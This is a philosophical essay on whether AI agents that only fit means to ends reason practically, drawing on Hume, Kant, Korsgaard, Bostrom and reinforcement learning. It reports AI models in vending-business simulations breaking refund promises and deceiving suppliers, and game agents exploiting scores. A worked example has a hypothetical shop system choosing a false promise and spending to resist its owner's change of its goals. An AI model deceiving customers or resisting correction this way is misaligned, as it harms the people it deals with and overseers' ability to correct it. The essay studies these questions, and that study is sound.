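# Instrumental rationality in AI systems and what philosophers of action say practical reasoning requires

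## Instrumental rationality, practical reasoning and the rational agent of AI research

Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. A traveller who sets an alarm to catch an early train shows it, and so does a burglar who learns the night watchman's hours. Nearly all philosophers count it as part of being rational in action, but they disagree about what else is required. Many followers of David Hume think nothing else is. Kantians, Aristotelians and several other schools think that an agent that only fits means to ends lacks something practical rationality needs, and some of them doubt that such an agent reasons about what to do at all.

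Artificial intelligence adds a new case to this old dispute. For decades AI researchers have called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, which looks much like instrumental rationality alone. Whether such a machine reasons practically, does part of what practical reasoning involves, or only imitates it is a philosophical question, but the answer also depends on two matters of fact: whether current systems have ends they can reason about, and whether better optimisation makes a system competent in situations nobody has specified for it.

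### Ends, means and the instrumental principle

An end is what an agent acts for, and a final end is one the agent pursues only for its own sake. When a woman walks into her dark office to read, lighting the room is one of her ends, but it is not a final end because she wants the light in order to read.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses "means" for causes, such as flicking a switch, and also for parts and preconditions. Playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata, and registering for a conference is a means to attending it. A means may also have only some chance of working, which matters once probabilities are considered.

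The instrumental principle requires an agent to take the means she believes necessary to an end she has adopted, or to give up the end. More exactly, an agent violates the principle if she intends an end, believes at the same time that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. An intention here is a commitment to an action or plan that settles what to do and guides further reasoning. For example, a dentist violates the principle if she intends to remove a tooth and believes she will do so only if she now intends to use her instruments, but does not intend to use them.

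The conditions are deliberately narrow. A dentist who knows that an extraction will hurt need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. A man who intends to go to Alaska can coherently decline to fly if he could also go by sea. A new doctoral student need not intend today to hand in the last form for her degree, provided she can trust herself to intend it when the day comes.

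The clause about giving up the end also matters. A ruler might intend to stay in power and believe that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. A principle that only required intending the necessary means would require him to intend the murder. On the wide-scope reading, he can satisfy the principle just as well by giving up his ambition or revising his belief. The principle therefore constrains how his attitudes fit together but leaves open which of them he should change.

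Being coherent in this way is different from having a good reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent notices it. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin is coherent when she mixes the petrol with tonic, but on any theory that ties reasons to the actual facts of her situation, she has no reason to drink it. Philosophers still dispute whether people have any reason to be coherent beyond their reasons for the particular things they intend.

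Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. A scholar reading a mystery novel, with a conference paper unfinished, reasons practically when she asks herself whether to read for another hour or go back to work. If she asked instead whether she was likely to finish the paper by Friday, her reasoning would be theoretical and would end in a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes practical reasoning as affecting intentions, and on some accounts its conclusion is itself an intention or even an action. It can fail to have this effect, since she may judge that she ought to work and still go on reading. Her question also requires a choice between two ends, so skill at finding means does not obviously answer it. On some accounts practical reasoning covers such choices, and on others it can only work out what follows from what she already wants.

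### Selecting an action and acting for a reason

The word "agent" covers several abilities that are easily confused. The simplest is action selection, meaning any process that outputs one of several available behaviours. A thermostat selects an action when it turns a boiler on or off, which does not imply that it reasons.

A system may also select actions efficiently for a goal. An observer can establish this from outside by comparing what the system does with what would serve the goal best. Russell and Norvig (1995) give two deliberately simple examples in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of what became the standard AI textbook. A clock is a degenerate agent that perceives nothing, yet moves its hands correctly most of the time. A calculator's square-root function takes keystrokes as input, displays a number as its action, and gets the answer right to about fifteen decimal places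 with a few lines of code. Russell and Norvig use the square-root function to show that high performance often requires no explicit knowledge of the standard by which observers measure it.

Acting for a reason means doing something because one takes a consideration to favour it, and not merely behaving in a way that happens to fit. Suppose a drinks machine jams, and the jam trips a lever that drops the customer's coins into the tray. In a nearby shop, an assistant refunds a customer because he never got his drink. Both return the money to the right person, but only the assistant treats the missing drink as a reason to return it. The difference would show in other cases. For example, she would also refund a customer whose can turned out to be empty, which the machine has no lever to do.

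Philosophers since Donald Davidson have commonly explained action by the agent's beliefs and desires. *Active Inference* (2026) builds on that tradition to test AI systems along three dimensions: the action should be intentional, it should be rational in light of the agent's mental states, and those states should causally explain it. The agent should also be able to weigh its options, as a person does when she eats ice cream knowing that it is bad for her. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) draws on much the same literature to argue that AI systems are not known to have mental states as philosophers have traditionally discussed them, which suggests that they lack the fundamental characteristics of agency.

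Going from "not known to have" to "lack" is a large step, and a different criterion gives a different result. *Against Coercion* (2026) distinguishes having aims and trying to achieve them, which many animals do, from responsiveness to reasons, the capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons. On this account, a weak form of that capacity is enough to meet the criterion, and current language models arguably show some of it. The disagreement is partly over facts about the models, but much of it arises because one criterion requires inner states and the other requires a pattern of response.

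### How AI research defined the rational agent

AI research took its notion of rationality from a line of thought about means, which Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. It did not adopt Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, the ability to see what is worth doing in a particular situation and act on it. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, arguing that one should maximise the expected value of the outcome, averaging over what might happen. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced external quantities such as money with an internal one, utility. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory axioms, such as the requirement that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms can be described as maximising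 expected utility.

The first AI researchers, in the 1940s and 1950s, needed an idea of intelligence to build on. Some tried to emulate human thought, but according to Russell, the idea that prevailed was rationality in the sense just described. He calls the resulting approach, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest, the standard model. As *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) recounts, the textbook distinguishes human-like from rational systems and thinking from acting, and the rational agent belongs under rational acting. Philosophical ideas had some part in this. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) traces 1990s work on systems that could reason about goals to the notion of agency as rational deliberation and intentional action, and notes that the phrase "intelligent agent" appeared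 on the cover of the textbook's first edition.

The textbook's definition of a rational agent, however, requires less than deliberation. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A performance measure sets the criteria of success. What is rational depends on that measure, everything the agent has perceived so far, what it knows about the environment, and the actions available to it. For each possible sequence of perceptions, an ideal rational agent takes whatever action it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given the evidence in the sequence and its built-in knowledge.

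The word "expect" separates rationality from luck. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend and is killed by a door that fell from a passing airliner. He was not irrational, since he could not have foreseen the door. Crossing without looking would have been irrational, because the risk is too great and a glance reduces it with little effort. Rational action therefore includes gathering information. Limited information and computing power also restrict what we can require of a real system, so *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) takes "rational" in this context to mean bounded rationality.

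Russell and Norvig say that outside observers set the performance measure. They considered asking the agent how satisfied it was, but rejected the idea because some agents could not answer and others would deceive themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted what they failed to get. They warn in a footnote that if designers reward a cleaning robot for the amount of dirt it collects, a clever robot may bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up. The designers should instead measure how clean the floor is.

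A system can be fully rational by the textbook definition while it remains open whether it has any ends at all. Philosophers use "end" to mean something the agent acts for, whereas a performance measure may exist only in the head of the person who judges the agent. Russell and Norvig state that the agent need not represent its goals, so it may do the right thing without knowing why, as the course notes *FAIKR Intelligent Agents* put it. The definition also places no limit on what the measure may reward. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a similar but much broader claim, that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

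Russell and Norvig also want agents that learn from their own experience and so succeed in a wide variety of environments. The dung beetle, by contrast, fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, it still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built an assumption into its behaviour, and the behaviour fails when that assumption is false. The strongest version of the chapter's requirement may be called world-competence: acting well across open-ended, changing situations whose relevant features are not listed in advance. The definition of a rational agent does not guarantee world-competence, since an agent can be ideal relative to poor senses and a short list of actions. For example, a clock that shows the wrong time after a flight to Australia is not irrational by that definition.

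### Expected utility and reward

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. With it, the expected utility of an action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and o is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The sign Σ means that we multiply these two values for each possible outcome and add the results. A maximising agent computes EU for each available action, or behaves as if it did, and takes the action with the highest EU.

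As a theory of human rationality, this goes beyond the instrumental principle, which deals with one end at a time. It considers all of a person's ends together, so her wish for leisure may have to yield to her wish for professional success. Critics doubt that rationality always requires maximising. Sensible people often settle for what is good enough, treat their earlier plans as mostly fixed, or give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome. Another difficulty is that if an observer infers a person's preferences from her behaviour, almost anything she does will count as maximising something. The theory can then no longer show that she has gone wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on practical reason observes. The same caution applies to a machine whose "goal" an observer has inferred from its outputs.

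Many systems act repeatedly, and their designers cannot list every outcome beforehand. Reinforcement learning, whose standard textbook is by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, handles such cases by giving the system a number, the reward, after each step. The system learns a policy, a rule that gives its action, or its probabilities of acting, in each situation. The aim is a policy that maximises

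J(π) = E( R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | π )

In this formula, π is the policy and J(π) is its score. R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards after the first, second and third steps, and the dots mean that the sum continues over later steps. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. E is the expected value, the average over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities, and the part after the bar means "if the system follows π". The discounted sum takes the place of the earlier U, and the outcome is now a whole course of events.

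The formula rests on what the field calls the reward hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning An Introduction Chapter 3*, a set of notes on Sutton and Barto's book, states it as the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. This claim is as much philosophical as technical. It is compatible with the instrumentalist view, but most defenders of rival views would reject it.

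Agents built on language models fit these formulas less neatly. Engineers first train a neural network to predict the next word in text. They then train it further by reward, so that outputs which score well become more probable. The model is then connected to tools and given a task in words, such as "run this shop at a profit". Its goal could be accurate prediction, the reward from training, or the instruction. Prediction and reward shaped the network, but it need not calculate either when it acts. The instruction is present when it acts, but contains no numbers and leaves much to interpretation. The model's written reasoning does not settle which of these is its goal, because, as *Against Coercion* notes, a language model can write a searching analysis and remain entirely passive in execution.

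### A shop that owes a refund

An invented case with a simple utility function avoids these complications. A system runs a small shop, and its utility is profit in dollars. The shop owes a customer a 20-dollar refund. If she returns, her business will be worth 15 dollars to the shop. The system can pay her, refuse, or promise to pay and then not do it, and we assume it accurately estimates the consequences of each option.

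| Action | What may follow | Expected profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The shop loses 20; she returns with probability 0.9 | −20 + 0.9 × 15 = −6.5 |
| Refuse | A payment dispute costing 25, with probability 0.3; she returns with probability 0.1 | −0.3 × 25 + 0.1 × 15 = −6.0 |
| Promise and not pay | She catches the deceit, at a cost of 40, with probability 0.2; she returns with probability 0.5 | −0.2 × 40 + 0.5 × 15 = −0.5 |

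The false promise comes out 5.5 dollars ahead. It would remain the best option until the chance of discovery rose to about 34 per cent, above which refusing would be better. Being honest and paying the customer would come out ahead if her future business were worth more than 30 dollars, but only because it would then be the better investment.

The calculation counts the 20 dollars as a cost of paying. The fact that the shop *owes* the money affects the result only by making a dispute or an angry discovery more likely. The system would pay if the owner changed the utility function to count each unpaid debt as a further loss of more than 6 dollars. But the system as described cannot reconsider its pursuit of profit in light of where the calculation has led, because the rule "take the action with the highest figure" includes no step for doing so. A person in its place could satisfy the instrumental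 principle by giving up the end, or by pursuing it only within limits.

Real systems have come close to this. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its bank balance at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar but then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar matters. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a competitive version, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails had no clear penalty, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three more recent models colluded with competitors, but all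 three deceived their suppliers.

These were simulations scored only on money, and they do not reproduce the simple arithmetic of the invented shop. GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 dollars in refunds in the competitive version and still won, so withholding refunds was evidently not necessary to win. An unpaid refund in such a test might come from a sound calculation, a poor one or none. In the invented shop, we know that the figures are right and that the system has followed them. It has chosen the most effective means to the only thing it values. It also holds a person's money and has made that person a promise it will not keep. Has anything gone wrong in its reasoning, or only in the goal it was given?

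## The view that practical rationality is only instrumental

An instrumentalist would fault only the shop system's goal. The system judged the consequences correctly and took the most effective means to what it valued, and on this view reasoning well about action requires nothing more. Reason can rank means by how well they serve an end, including ends that are themselves means to something further, but it cannot rank final ends, so a bad final end is not a mistake in reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view appears to threaten the rational authority of morality. If it is true, someone who cares nothing for other people can cheat them without being irrational.

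### Hume's argument and its modern form

David Hume gave the classic argument for this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Book 2, Part 3, Section 3. He thought reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or infers causes and effects from experience. Neither kind moves anyone to act without a further motive, which has to come from a passion, Hume's word for desires, aversions and emotions. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to settle his debts, and a person who learns that one thing causes another will do nothing about it if she is indifferent to both.

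Hume also argued that a passion cannot conflict with reason. He held that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent the world as being a certain way, so it cannot be false. An angry man is in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", and wrote that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. He thought that when people call a passion unreasonable because it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work, the mistake lies in the judgement and not in the passion.

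The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to believe, since an angry man is usually angry about something. Modern Humeans tend to rely on a weaker claim. A person should change a belief that does not match the world, but she can keep a desire that does not match it and change the world instead. A desire is therefore not mistaken just because it is unfulfilled, and it is unclear what other fact could show that it is.

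A more recent argument starts from what happens when one person criticises another's ends. Suppose a woman's final end is to own the world's largest collection of matchboxes, and her brother tells her that she is wasting her life. If he points out that she never sees her children, he may persuade her, but only because she cares about her children. He has then criticised the collecting as an obstacle to something else she wants. If he says only that matchboxes are not worth it, and nothing she cares about supports this, it is hard to see how reasoning could bring her to his view. Bernard Williams argued along these lines in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. The same thought applies to a machine. Choosing between two utility functions would require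 a superior goal that made one of them better, as Müller and Cannon put it, without endorsing the view, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021).

Williams thought deliberation involves more than calculating means. A person who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would be entertaining, and someone who vividly imagines getting what she wants may stop wanting it. An instrumentalist can accept this, and so can allow people to revise their ends a good deal, as long as they start from what they already care about.

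That proviso is the argument's weak point. People change their beliefs in response to evidence without first having a desire that the evidence serves. If reasoning can produce a new belief this way, a critic may ask why it could never produce a new motive. The instrumentalist has to answer that no one has shown how it would, which shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the question.

### What an instrumentalist can criticise

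An instrumentalist can still criticise someone who mixes petrol with tonic because she falsely believes the petrol is gin, or a dentist who intends to pull a tooth but does not intend to use the instruments she needs to do it. An instrumentalist can also criticise preferences that do not fit together, usually by appealing to the money pump argument.

Suppose a trader can rent one of three pitches for his stall. He prefers the market to the harbour, the station to the market, and the harbour to the station, and he would pay 10 dollars for each switch to a pitch he prefers. If he starts at the harbour, he will pay to move to the market, then to the station, then back to the harbour, where he will be 30 dollars poorer. A landlord who repeated the offers a hundred times would take 3,000 dollars from him. The trader's mistake is to hold all three preferences together. Any one of them is fine by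 itself, and the argument gives no reason to give up one rather than another.

A little foresight would protect him, however. Suppose he knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the series. At the market, he can see that going on to the station would lead him back to the harbour, 30 dollars down. He prefers the market to the harbour, so he stays, having paid 10 dollars for a move he wanted. Defenders of the argument have devised more elaborate schemes that make traders with foresight lose money too. Some AI researchers go further and expect training to remove any departure from maximising expected utility, because such departures lead to sure losses. Tarsney (2025) assumes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that artificial agents will maximise expected utility, but is sceptical of this justification.

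Moreover, the loss is a reason to criticize the trader only because he wants the money. So even this criticism depends on an end he already has, as the instrumentalist says it must.

The shop system passes all these tests. Its estimates are accurate, it takes the best means, and its preferences cannot be circular, because it ranks its options by a single number. A human shopkeeper who made the same false promise could usually be criticized more. He might want people to trust him, think of himself as honest, or like the customer, and the promise would then conflict with these other ends. The system has no other ends, so an instrumentalist can call it dangerous and its conduct wrong, and can urge the owner to switch it off, but cannot say that it has reasoned badly.

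### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) applies the independence of ends to possible minds. Its orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. A brilliant AI could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to have as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

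He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that designers could easily give a highly intelligent system whatever goal they chose.

Hume's theory that motivation always requires a separate desire supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis by removing an objection to it. If beliefs alone could motivate, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover moral truths and be moved by them. On Hume's theory, the agent could discover those truths without being moved. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory. Even if beliefs can sometimes motivate, a strong enough standing desire might override them. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without ever forming the motivating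 beliefs, or have a mind so alien that it contained nothing much like beliefs and desires.

The orthogonality thesis is therefore weaker than instrumentalism, because clever agents could have terrible goals even if those goals are open to rational criticism. Bostrom discusses a man invented by Derek Parfit who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He chooses agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, because he needs only the claim that such a man could be excellent at planning. A Kantian could agree that the shop system and a far more capable version of it are possible, and still call both irrational.

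### Müller and Cannon on two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think that this narrow definition of intelligence causes trouble for a well-known argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct the argument from two premises:

- **The singularity claim:** people may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- **The orthogonality thesis:** any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

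The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Müller and Cannon accept both premises when read charitably, but they argue that the premises then use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion does not follow. The singularity claim is plausible for general intelligence, meaning more of the kind people have. This includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on the goal.

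Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout does not help. If both premises concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful, because a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board and does not threaten anyone. To become a threat, it would have to leave the frame of chess and realise that it needs electricity, or that it could win by weakening its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They say that a system that could widen its frame like the general should also be able to ask whether winning at chess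 matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. They must also assume that it could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

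Judging by the shop system, the line need not be arbitrary. To estimate the chance that a deceived customer will return, the system has to predict how people regard broken promises. It can therefore represent the thought that promises ought to be kept and use it to lie more effectively, though the thought itself adds nothing to any option's score. The relevant difference is between thoughts that inform the system's predictions and thoughts that change what it values. Müller and Cannon could reply that knowing what people believe about promises falls short of seeing for oneself that promises should be kept. An instrumentalist who takes that reply seriously has to explain what would happen if the system did see that promises should be kept.

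### Whether a superintelligence must be moral

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly superior to people intellectually, need not act morally. It might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on those answers. It would also have no motive to change its goal, since doing so would usually lead to fewer paperclips. Dung grants that such a system could probably reflect on its goals, but claims that it might have no motive to.

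People do reconsider their final ends, so Dung needs a reason to expect machines to differ. He suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This is unconvincing because some people starve themselves for a cause, and most people pursue friendship or knowledge for its own sake, so friendship and knowledge are final ends in the ordinary sense. His stronger suggestion is that the goals of many AI systems come from training processes that are independent of the systems' own reasoning.

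Dung supports the orthogonality thesis by pointing to reinforcement learning. Engineers can choose almost any reward function, as long as it gives reward often enough for the system to learn. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in endless circles because doing so scored points, and their skill did not lead them to a better goal. But these systems are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether just any reward could train a system to solve a wide range of real problems. Peter Railton (2020), whom Dung discusses, suspects that it could not. Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that engineers could not easily remove moral sensitivity without damaging general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis would then still hold as a claim about what is possible, but wicked superintelligences would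 be unlikely.

Another objection comes from metaethics, the study of the nature of morality. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it, a claim called moral internalism. If all three assumptions hold, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. But those who believe in objective moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer specialists hold both views than these figures might suggest.

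Dung replies that the argument mistakes a claim about words and concepts for a prediction. An internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might know every theory and be unmoved by all of them. She would say that when he calls killing wrong, he is not making a genuine moral judgement. Similarly, if a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the machine had not really meant what it said, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

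The reply defeats the argument from internalism, but it does not prove that practical rationality is only instrumental. Someone who rejects instrumentalism can say that the professor and the machine are both defective in reason, however good they are at everything else. Neither Dung nor Müller and Cannon settle the original question of whether revising one's final ends is an exercise of reason or simply a change in what one wants. They disagree less about the danger than they may seem to, since Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage.

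Language models complicate this debate because they show moral understanding. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that designers of advanced systems may not have to reduce every goal to a crude formula that invites disaster. The exchange is good evidence that an AI need not interpret its instructions in a stupidly literal way, but it is weaker evidence about motivation, since Dung already grants that a system can answer a moral question correctly. The more recent models that deceived their suppliers in the vending simulations could probably have explained why this was wrong.

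### From useful means to dangerous ones

Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what an unfamiliar AI would do, even if its final goals could be almost anything. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for nearly every goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An instrumentalist can therefore draw alarming predictions from a theory that does not rank final goals.

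Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. He asks what "promotes" means. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but more likely than what? Suppose a job applicant will get the post if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin therefore compares actions in pairs:

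Doing φ rather than ψ promotes goal G if P(G | φ) > P(G | ψ)

With almost any goal, an agent does better with vast resources than with none. But this is alarming only if the agent has no option in between, and it usually has one. For many goals, vast resources are no better than moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

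This shows that Bostrom's conclusion depends more on the content of the goal than his general statement suggests. But the gum example is less secure than it looks, because an agent that maximises the probability of having the gum, and can never be certain of getting it, might raise that probability slightly with a second dollar or a guard at the door. Whether the argument is reassuring therefore depends on whether an agent stops when success is likely enough. Sharadin also argues that these reasons to acquire extra resources would probably be very weak, and an agent with any other concerns could easily have stronger reasons to leave the resources alone.

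Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that AI agents would seek power, by which he means roughly the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. Suppose one road leads only to paperclips, while another leaves a choice between stamps and digits of pi. The agent is equally likely to value each of the three outcomes most, so the chance that it takes the road with the choice is two in three. But if one road leaves a choice between paperclips and stamps, and the other a choice between pi and sand, neither gives more power in a sense that would help predict which road the agent takes. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every set of options. He concludes that predictions of power-seeking are more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or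 nearly absolute power.

An agent will not necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A prediction of catastrophe requires agents that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish this. An instrumentalist can agree with him, but will add that fairness restrains Thorstad only because he happens to value it, so it would not restrain the shop system, which does not value fairness.

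### Keeping one's goals

The pairwise comparison does less to weaken another of Bostrom's examples, the preservation of final goals. Here the alternative to keeping a goal is losing it, and for most goals that extend into the future, an agent is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it later. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, although it should readily change its subgoals when it learns something new.

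Suppose the shop system's owner plans to change its utility function so that each unpaid debt counts as a further loss of 10 dollars, and the system expects a hundred more customers like the one it cheated. After the change, it would pay them, at an expected cost of 6.5 dollars each. Without the change, it would make them false promises, at an expected cost of 0.5 dollars each. By its current utility function, the change would therefore cost it 600 dollars, and it would spend up to that amount to prevent the change if it could. It would do so even if it didn't resent the owner or value its own existence.

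Bostrom lists exceptions, in which an agent's present goals give it a reason to change its final goals. An agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might also want to become more compassionate, or to drop part of a complicated utility function if storing it would take more resources than it is likely to be worth. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, reaches a similar result with decision theory. Even if an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality gives it some bias towards preserving them.

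In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Before an agent drops a goal, it may be doing everything the goal requires. Afterwards, the goal no longer requires anything of it. So there is no time at which the agent has a goal and fails to take the necessary means. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually instrumentally rational. He denies only that giving it up is instrumentally irrational.

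One critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She does not press it. By the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she neglects nothing then. But on the first day she did want it blue, and she failed to do something she knew was necessary. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that the usual rule about taking necessary means does not apply when the means is keeping the goal itself, since Marian will no longer have the goal when she fails to finish the wall.

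The critic has the stronger argument. The instrumental principle concerns the means an agent now believes necessary, and keeping a goal can be one of them. If Marian still intends a blue wall and knowingly leaves the button alone, she violates the principle on the first day. But she can also comply by giving up the end. If she stops wanting the wall blue at the moment she decides about the button, she doesn't violate the principle. This smaller version of the timing problem remains, and it shows that the instrumental principle alone does not forbid a change of goals.

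An agent that maximises expected utility is in a different position, because for such an agent changing its utility function is one more action to score. The result depends on which utility function does the scoring. Another participant in the discussion expresses the difference in two formulas:

E( Σ V₀(sₜ) ) and E( Σ Vₜ(sₜ) )

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the agent's present utility function, and Vₜ is its utility function at time t. Each formula gives the expected total utility over all future times. An agent that maximises the total on the left judges the whole future by its present goals, so it will normally protect them. An agent that maximises the total on the right judges each moment by the goals it will have then. It does not protect its present goals, but if it could rewrite itself, it would want goals that are very easy to achieve.

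Bostrom's prediction is therefore sound for agents that judge the future by their present goals. Southan agrees that AI systems may well turn out to be such agents, but points out that the prediction would then depend on how people build them and not on instrumental rationality alone. Experiments are needed to find out how far current language models have stable preferences of this kind.

The dispute also exposes a difficulty for the instrumentalist. On this view, the shop system would make no mistake if it dropped profit tomorrow and took up counting sand, or if it carried on as before. It could also drop an end, without error, whenever the means became unwelcome. It is then unclear how having an end could ever require the system to do anything, and Christine Korsgaard's Kantian objection starts from this problem.

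## The Kantian view that reasoning about means depends on reasons for ends

A woman decides in January to run a marathon in October. In March it rains for a week and she stays indoors. If she still intends to run the marathon and believes she must train that week to do it, she violates the instrumental principle. But she can comply again by giving up the marathon. If she may give it up whenever training is unpleasant, her end never requires her to go out in the rain.

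In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that nothing requires people to take the means to their ends unless reason also requires them to have some ends. Most philosophers take the instrumental principle for granted, but Korsgaard asks what gives it authority. She concludes that instrumentalism is incoherent, not merely incomplete.

Her argument develops ideas from Kant. For Kant, "you ought to exercise" is a hypothetical imperative if it applies only to people who will to be healthy. A categorical imperative applies to every rational being, whatever their ends. The basic one, according to Kant, is to act only on principles that you could will as laws for everyone.

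### Korsgaard's argument in steps

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A norm tells an agent what she ought to do, so she must be able to violate it.
2. If a person's end were simply whatever she in fact pursues, she could never fail to take what she believes to be the means to it. Any apparent failure would show that she was pursuing something else.
3. The instrumental principle is a norm, so willing an end must be different from actually pursuing it.
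4. Willing an end must also be different from wanting it, because people want many things without having to do anything about them.
5. Willing an end is therefore a commitment, by which a person requires herself to take the means.
6. Such a commitment can hold her when she no longer feels like keeping it only if she has a reason for the end.
7. The instrumental principle therefore depends on reasons for ends, and cannot be the only principle of practical reason.

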